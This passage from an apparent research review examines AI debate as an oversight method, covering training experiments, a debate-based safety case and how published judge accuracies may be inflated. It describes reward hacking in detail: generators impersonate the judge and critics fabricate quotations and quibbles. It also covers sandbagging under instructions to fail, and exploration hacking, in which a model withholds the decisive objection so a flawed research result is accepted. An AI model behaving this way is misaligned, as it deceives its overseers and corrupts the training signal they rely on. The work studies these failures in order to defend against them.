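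| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward keeps rising |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The peaks differ little, and the researchers consider stability after the peak more important, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. Debate took longer to peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the generator.

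Without a critic, the generator learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic present, the generator did not learn to write these comments, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

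The study supports the argument that the inequality caused by reluctance is temporary. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. One version of its prompt called it an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure of its role. Another version asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and told it never to suggest that the solution was correct. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way, attacking solutions whether or not they were correct.

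Training also overcame instructions to fail. The researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, and at first it did, sometimes writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Training then raised its peak accuracy to roughly that of a generator with normal instructions. The researchers call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a tendency built in by earlier training.

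### Winning by exploiting the judge

The trained critic was willing to argue for falsehoods, but it did not always argue well. It found real gaps in solutions but also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. In preliminary runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques, exploited the judge's preference for long texts, and won on almost every problem. The generator's accuracy then collapsed, according to the post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

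The researchers restricted the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the generator's accuracy remained stable. The balance between the two roles therefore came from the researchers' choice of limit. Training had turned an unwilling critic into one with an advantage, since it could read the solution before deciding how to attack it. Some errors also take more than 150 words to explain, so a critic that finds one may be unable to show it to the judge.

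*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes the same problem with an open model, Qwen3-30B, as both debaters. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language. When it had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in the first and denounced it in the second, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving. A generator that usually loses can still learn from the difference between losing badly and losing narrowly. The researchers suggest penalising critiques that the generator can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

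The DeepMind team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic fabricated quotations and errors, which easily swayed the weakened judge. Giving the generator an extra reply made verdicts more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. The generator used part of its reply for capital letters and accusations against the critic, so the improvement did not come from either side being more civil.

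These critics had an incentive to say that the solution was wrong even when it was correct. To find out whether a critic could learn to help the judge, the researchers froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. In one version, they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. This critic had to defend correct solutions as well as expose incorrect ones, and it improved only slowly.

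Progress was slow even though the model could recognise correct solutions and the reward favoured saying so, which suggests that knowing the truth was not enough to get the judge to accept it. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. They conclude that winning a judge over to the true solution after a flawed derivation is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting blind spots. The rules add to the difficulty because a flawed derivation can still end in the right answer, so a judge that has accepted the critic's objection may still have to solve the problem to know who should win.

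Tricks also seem to carry over to new questions more easily than real skill does. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the generator that learned from the answer key did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The generator that learned from the judge alone lost less of its reward on new problems. This may be because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while the mathematics differs. If that holds for debate in general, training may teach both sides the shared tricks first and the arguments specific to each question later, if at all.

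It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, debates against frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, which suggests that generator and critic have to learn together. But Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found that the difference between optimising both sides and optimising only the proposer against a fixed critic was within the margin of error. They optimised by choosing among existing drafts of code, puzzle solutions and formal proofs instead of updating the models. Selection cannot produce arguments that a model would almost never write, so the results may understate what a critic could learn.

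### What the safety case requires

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. The developer trains the system through debate (for example, prover-estimator debate) and keeps training it while it is in use. The sketch has to establish that, at an equilibrium of the debate game, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. This result is useful only if training has reached such an equilibrium.

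The sketch divides this requirement into three claims. The first is that there is an equilibrium that models with realistic computing power could play. The second is that training has converged, so that small changes to either debater's behaviour no longer increase its reward. Diminishing returns and reasonable-looking outputs would support this. The third, which is by far the hardest to establish, is that training has converged close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by playing differently, even in ways it has never tried.

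The DeepMind team matched each version of the generator against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and vice versa. The generator kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, after which neither consistently beat the other's neighbouring versions. The team saw no clear sign of the two cycling through strategies. But a pair of debaters can be stable because neither has found a much better strategy, and matches between neighbouring versions would not reveal that one exists.

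A model might also deliberately hold back behaviour that would earn a high reward, so that training will not reinforce it. This is called exploration hacking. Suppose the research system is trying to get a flawed result accepted. It presents the result as the prover, then as the critic always raises a minor objection instead of the decisive one it has found. The judge accepts the result, and training rewards the prover. Reward levels off and the transcripts look sensible, so training appears to have settled. But the critic could win by raising the decisive objection, so the debaters are not at a global equilibrium. The theorem about honesty at equilibrium therefore does not apply, and the developer has no guaranteed limit on the share of wrong answers.

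In self-play, the same model plays both prover and critic. If the two rewards always add up to one, a critic that deliberately loses by withholding an objection gives up exactly what the prover gains, so the model loses no reward overall. This strategy could fail if the model states the objection by accident and wins, because training would then reinforce stating it. Over 80,000 speeches, there would be about 80 such accidents if they happened once in a thousand speeches, but only about an 8% chance of even one if they happened once in a million.

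The argument also fails if the dishonest side holds back, though this looks more benign. A model with a strong aversion to lying might never try its best false arguments. The honest side would then win easily but get no practice against strong lies, and nobody would learn whether the judge could resist them. If later training or a new prompt made the model willing to lie, it could find winning lies that its opponent had never had to answer. The safety case requires both sides to have tried everything that would earn substantially more reward, whatever their motive for holding back.

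The sketch therefore calls for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. The sketch does not yet have a way to obtain them and describes this as a major gap. One idea is to take a trusted model, choose the best of many drafts and estimate how much more reward further searching would find. Another is to freeze the prover and train the critic further. If the prover's reward hardly drops, the prover was probably not relying on a strategy that a better critic could defeat. This test would mislead the developer if the critic was holding back.

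The DeepMind researchers state the same condition in their post: debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win. They hope to start with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude and train them in a way that discourages collusion.

### Training debaters that hold back

In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested whether training could remove a model's habit of holding back. In their first experiment, a fixed model answered exam questions and lied on half of them. A critic based on Llama 3.1 8B had to agree or disagree with each answer. The researchers used only questions whose answers the critic knew, and first fine-tuned it to defer to the other model on health questions. The fine-tuned critic caught 8% of the lies about health, compared with 56% for the original Llama model.

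The critic was then trained with simulated judges of different reliability. Catching a lie always earned a reward of 1. Deferring to a lie about health earned nothing if the judge noticed and 1 if it did not. With a judge that noticed 10% of the time, deferring earned 0.9 on average, only slightly less than catching the lie. The less reliable the judge, the further the critic remained behind one that had never learned to defer. Even with a perfect judge, the critic recovered slowly. After 6,380 training steps it caught about 74% of the lies and was still improving, while critics that had never learned to defer had levelled off near 90% long before. Real language models acting as judges did slightly worse than simulated judges that noticed equally often.

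The second experiment used full self-play debates. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-30B to answer every question wrongly, then trained it through debate with a prompt telling it to keep failing on health questions and answer the others normally. Accuracy on the other topics recovered nearly to its original level, but accuracy on health questions recovered much more slowly, and longer debates slowed it further.

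Performance on health questions was slow to recover because learning transferred poorly from other topics, not because the debaters had found a clever way to hold back. Judges usually penalised them when they tried to, and the two sides agreed with each other less on health questions than on others. Normally, a model that relearns how to answer history questions also gets better at medicine. But once a model had begun its reasoning on health questions by thinking about how to fail, practice on other topics hardly helped, and only about 14% of the training questions were about health. When Brown and colleagues raised that share to half, both groups recovered at the same rate. Removing the instruction to fail made the learning transfer almost perfectly.

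These are small models with artificial habits, and the researchers did not test realistic countermeasures. But the same split could occur between the two sides of a debate. A model that begins each dishonest speech by considering how far it is willing to go may gain little from practising honest ones. Assigning sides at random would at least give each side half of the training. A critic paired with a good generator gets a less even mix, because it can practise exposing falsehoods only when the solution is wrong, which happens less often as the generator improves.

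## What unequal debaters do to the headline numbers

Training may eventually make both sides argue as hard as they can, but most published accuracies come from models that nobody had trained to debate. If those models argued badly for wrong answers, their results could make debate look more robust than it is. The argument has four steps:

1. Judge accuracy depends on how well the dishonest debater argues.
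2. The dishonest debaters in published experiments argued badly.
3. A capable dishonest debater that wanted to win would argue better.
4. Judges would therefore be less accurate against such a debater than the published figures suggest.

### Objections to each step

Accuracy depends on how strong the dishonest debater is, at least when the judge cannot see the story. In a tournament match between two copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, one had 16 drafts to choose from and the other had one. The copy with one draft lost most of the debates in which it defended the truth. Accuracy changed little in experiments that improved both debaters at once, but there the effects could have cancelled out. Kenton and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling and extra turns made little difference. Khan and colleagues tested debaters ranging from plain GPT-4 to GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts, and human judges who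 read the finished debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time.

The dishonest debaters do not all seem to have been weak. GPT-4 was weak in 2023, and so were the models that pointed out their own planted errors in exam questions. But university debaters deceived 40% of their judges in consultancy, although misleading a judge is easier when nobody replies, and Claude Opus 4.5 moved people towards false statements about as often as towards true ones. In 2025, Carro and colleagues found that models could produce more elaborate arguments, which another model rated more highly, when they argued against their own beliefs. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their models tended to be honest, and say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones.

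A debater that tries harder may not argue any better, because some wrong answers have no good defense. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the trained critics often replaced concessions with quibbles, which can win debates. The critic also easily swayed a weakened judge with invented errors. A debater that is more willing to argue could therefore lower judge accuracy without finding a better argument.

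The most serious objection to the conclusion is that the honest debater would probably improve too. A model that learns to build a misleading case may also learn to rebut one. When researchers trained Llama 3 8B through self-play, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the training apparently made the model more persuasive on both sides.

The argument therefore works best when only the dishonest debater improves. It does not show that accuracy will fall as models get better at both roles, because that depends on which side has more room to improve. The answer affects published results in different ways.

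### Absolute accuracy

The best-known result with human judges from Khan and colleagues is 88% accuracy, which corresponds to a 346-point rating lead for the honest side. Suppose a perfect dishonest debater would gain 150 points over the one they used, and a perfect honest debater would gain 100 (both figures are invented). Accuracy would fall to 76% if only the dishonest side improved and rise to 93% if only the honest side did. If both improved, it would be 85%, so the published figure would be only slightly too high.

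Honest debaters' poor use of evidence contributed to about two-thirds of the wrong verdicts, so correcting it could raise accuracy to about 96% at most. Nobody has a comparable estimate for dishonest debaters, whose errors are harder to estimate.

The distribution of errors provides some indirect evidence. When Khan and colleagues combined several people's verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%. Most wrong verdicts were therefore on questions that other judges answered correctly. A better dishonest debater might more often persuade nearly every judge of a false answer, and combining verdicts would then help much less.

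In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, people reached 57.6% accuracy. This result looks more worrying because the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4-Turbo. But better lying is not the only plausible explanation for the difference, since these judges also had no verified quotations from a story and most of them began with the wrong answer.

Weak dishonest debaters also inflate debate's advantage over a judge working alone, since no debater affects the score of a judge working alone. Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. If the dishonest debaters were holding back, the advantage would be even smaller against ones that tried their hardest, unless the honest debaters also had a lot of room to improve.

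### Debate's lead over consultancy

A weak dishonest expert makes both debate and consultancy look better, so it does not necessarily exaggerate the gap between them. The clearest example is Michael and colleagues' comparison of human experts with GPT-4.

| Judge accuracy | Human experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, expert has the correct answer | About 88% | 74% |
| Consultancy, expert has the incorrect answer | 60% | 87% |
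| Consultancy overall | 74% | 80% |
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Debate's lead | 10 points | −2 points |

Judges easily saw through GPT-4 when it argued for wrong answers, so an opponent had little to add. If its dishonest consultants had deceived judges 40% of the time, as the human ones did, consultancy accuracy would have been 67%, the average of 74% with honest consultants and 60% with dishonest ones. Debate would then have led by 11 points instead of trailing by 2, assuming its accuracy stayed at 78%.

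That condition is generous to debate, because a better liar would probably win more debates too. Every debate has a dishonest debater, but only half of consultancies have a dishonest consultant. In this example, judges' error rate with dishonest consultants rises by 27 percentage points, which lowers overall consultancy accuracy by 13.5 points. Debate's lead grows only if debate accuracy falls by less than 13.5 points. In general, better lying widens the lead only if the honest debater prevents more than half of the extra errors it would otherwise cause.

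Human opponents may well have managed this, since dishonest human experts succeeded less than half as often in debates as in consultancies. Michael and colleagues take the overall pattern as evidence that skill makes debate more accurate and consultancy less so. The results fit this interpretation, but the samples are small. By a rough calculation, a 12-point difference between the two leads would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The human experts were also better at arguing for correct answers, so the comparison does not isolate their skill at lying.

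A large lead can also result from a poor baseline. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, debate led consultancy by 10 points with human judges and 22 with model judges. With the model judges, consultancy accuracy was just 54%. A consultant who won every time would reduce consultancy accuracy to 50%, whatever happened in debate. In the arithmetic experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, consultancy gave the truth less of an advantage than leaving the judge to work alone. A single argument with no conversation also worked better than consultancy, perhaps because the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge.

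In the 2026 human results from Carro and colleagues, judges ended about 9 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, even though those who read debates had started about 10 points lower. Accuracy therefore improved by about 19 points more in debate than in consultancy. The groups were small, but weak lying in consultancy cannot explain this result, because the consultant was persuasive when it was wrong.

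### When the wrong answers are the model's own mistakes

Elasky and colleagues published a comparison in May 2026 that doesn't assign anyone a wrong answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A strong model proposed a solution to each problem, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Hidden tests or the target grid determined whether it actually was.

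The judges evaluated the same solutions in several ways. In answer-only judging, they saw only the problem and the solution. In open consultancy, they also read the proposer's defence, and in debate they heard from a critic as well. The table gives the share of all verdicts that were wrong, and the approximate share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted, calculated from the published error rates.

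| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Wrong verdicts: answer only / consultancy / debate | Wrong solutions accepted: answer only / consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24% / 19% / 8% | 36% / 49% / 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37% / 30% / 19% | 40% / 70% / 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 22% / 20% / 12% | 64% / 61% / 33% |
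| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 17% / 18% / 17% | 40% / 42% / 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 25% / 24% / 22% | 32% / 38% / 43% |

Debate substantially reduced errors in the top three pairings, where the critic was better overall than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but made little difference in the other two. The overall error rates don't show which kinds of error changed. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, debate was much more accurate than answer-only judging, but the judge accepted slightly more wrong solutions. The improvement came from rejecting fewer correct solutions, about 1% after a debate compared with 35% when the judge worked alone.

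The proposers defended their own solutions, 26% to 40% of which were wrong, depending on the model and task. They had not been told to lie, so they had no obvious reason to argue less forcefully for the wrong ones. This removes the most common objection to experiments with assigned sides, which is that debaters may hold back when told to defend a wrong answer.

These proposers were not trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive model could write a program with the flaw that a critic was least likely to find. Even without deception, the critics endorsed 22% to 53% of the wrong solutions. The results are good evidence about catching honest mistakes, but they may overstate how well the same critics would catch sabotage.

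Much of the lead also depended on the judge. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate at first led consultancy by 14 percentage points on macro-F1. The lead fell to 7 points when Elasky and colleagues removed instructions telling the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and check the solution in a prescribed way. With a stronger judge and the original instructions, it was 3 points. With both changes, it was 2 points and no longer statistically significant. The debaters and their arguments stayed the same, and debate's score stayed between 83% and 85%. The lead shrank because consultancy's score rose.

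Extra computation does not seem to explain the original lead. Adding a second consultant with its own solution did not help the judge in either of the two pairings tested, and in one it made the judge worse. The critic's first assessment accounted for nearly all of debate's benefit. In the three pairings where debate helped, removing all later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. A proposer with a wrong solution therefore rarely persuaded the judge to dismiss a good objection, but these proposers had not been trained to do so.

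### The trend with persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. This is the most encouraging published result because it suggests that debate will keep working as models improve, but it is also the easiest to extrapolate too far.

Honesty training could produce such a trend if the more capable models were more reluctant to lie. A later model that was both capable and willing to lie could then reverse the trend.

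The best evidence against reluctance to lie as the explanation is that extra drafts helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones, but did not help incorrect debaters more than correct ones. Reluctance to lie should have held the model back in both consultancy and debate, but only debaters faced an opponent.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether debater skill affected human judges as it had affected model judges. In January 2024, they collected 519 human judgements on 32 questions, using two debaters with low tournament ratings, Claude 2.1 with four drafts and GPT-3.5-Turbo with sixteen. Judges were less accurate after these debates than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. GPT-4-Turbo was much more persuasive than the two weaker models when it argued alone as a consultant, but people were better at finding the truth when it debated itself.

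This is hard to explain by GPT-4-Turbo being a poor liar. But the measure of persuasiveness as a consultant covers arguments for both correct and incorrect answers, so the test does not completely separate lying from general skill. The experiments also used different questions, and the three models differed in their training. Judges did about equally well with both weaker debaters, so the evidence from human judges looks more like a gap between GPT-4 and the other two models than a steady trend.

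In the GPT-4 experiments, human judges' accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%, with no clear sign that extra drafts improved it. The trend among model judges also weakened when GPT-4-Base, rather than the judge's own model, selected the drafts, so some of the original improvement may have come from tailoring arguments to the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters increased accuracy only modestly on a wider range of tasks.

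None of these experiments trained a model to be as convincing as possible. Fabien Roger, who proposed open consultancy, asked in a discussion of the study by Kenton and colleagues whether a model trained that way would still do best by arguing for the answer it believes. The trend among prompted models cannot answer his question. The small gain from self-play training is more relevant, but it comes from an 8-billion-parameter model on a single reading task.

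### What a study should report

Researchers could answer many of these doubts by publishing results separately for correct and incorrect answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show why with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. The OpenTrust judge would therefore be over 90% accurate on that sample, even though it accepted every wrong answer the model gave.

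In consultancy, this breakdown means reporting the judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants. In debates with assigned answers, both sides are always present, so researchers need to report each debater's win rate separately for correct and incorrect answers. An average of the two win rates doesn't show whether a strong debater is better at defending the truth, better at defending falsehoods, or both.

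Studies should also report how often the dishonest debater concedes or refuses, and give accuracy both with and without those debates. Neither figure is necessarily right. If accuracy is 90% overall, and the dishonest debater concedes in a fifth of the debates, all of which the judge gets right, accuracy in the rest is 87.5%. If models mostly concede when the wrong answer can't be defended, the honest side would have won most of those debates anyway, and accuracy against a debater that conceded less often would probably lie between the two figures.

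To measure the effect of unequal debaters, researchers have to pair weak and strong debaters on both the honest and dishonest sides. The numbers below are invented but consistent with the Elo model.

| Judge accuracy | Weak dishonest debater | Strong dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| Weak honest debater | 70% | 48% |
| Strong honest debater | 90% | 78% |

A study that used only self-play would report accuracies of 70% and 78%, which would reasonably suggest that accuracy rises with skill. It would miss the 48% result, which matters if a developer uses an older, trusted model to challenge a newer one. Testing both an ordinary and a helpful-only version of the same model would also show how much of the difference came from willingness to lie.

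Finally, studies should report how much effort went into each side, including the number of drafts, the computation, the tools and private reasoning, and the time and pay of any human debaters. Totals for a whole debate are not enough. Elasky and colleagues report that a puzzle debate with the Claude models used about 108,000 tokens, compared with 90,000 for consultancy and 25,000 for answer-only judging. These figures help compare the total computation each method used, but they do not show whether the proposer or the critic did more of the work. With assigned sides, a model that wrote 800 words of private notes for the correct answer and 200 for the incorrect one would probably not be trying equally hard for both.

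Researchers could test the effect of effort by giving the honest debater a fixed number of drafts and the dishonest debater one, four, sixteen and then sixty-four. If the judge's accuracy is still falling at sixty-four, they still don't know how far a more determined opponent could lower it.
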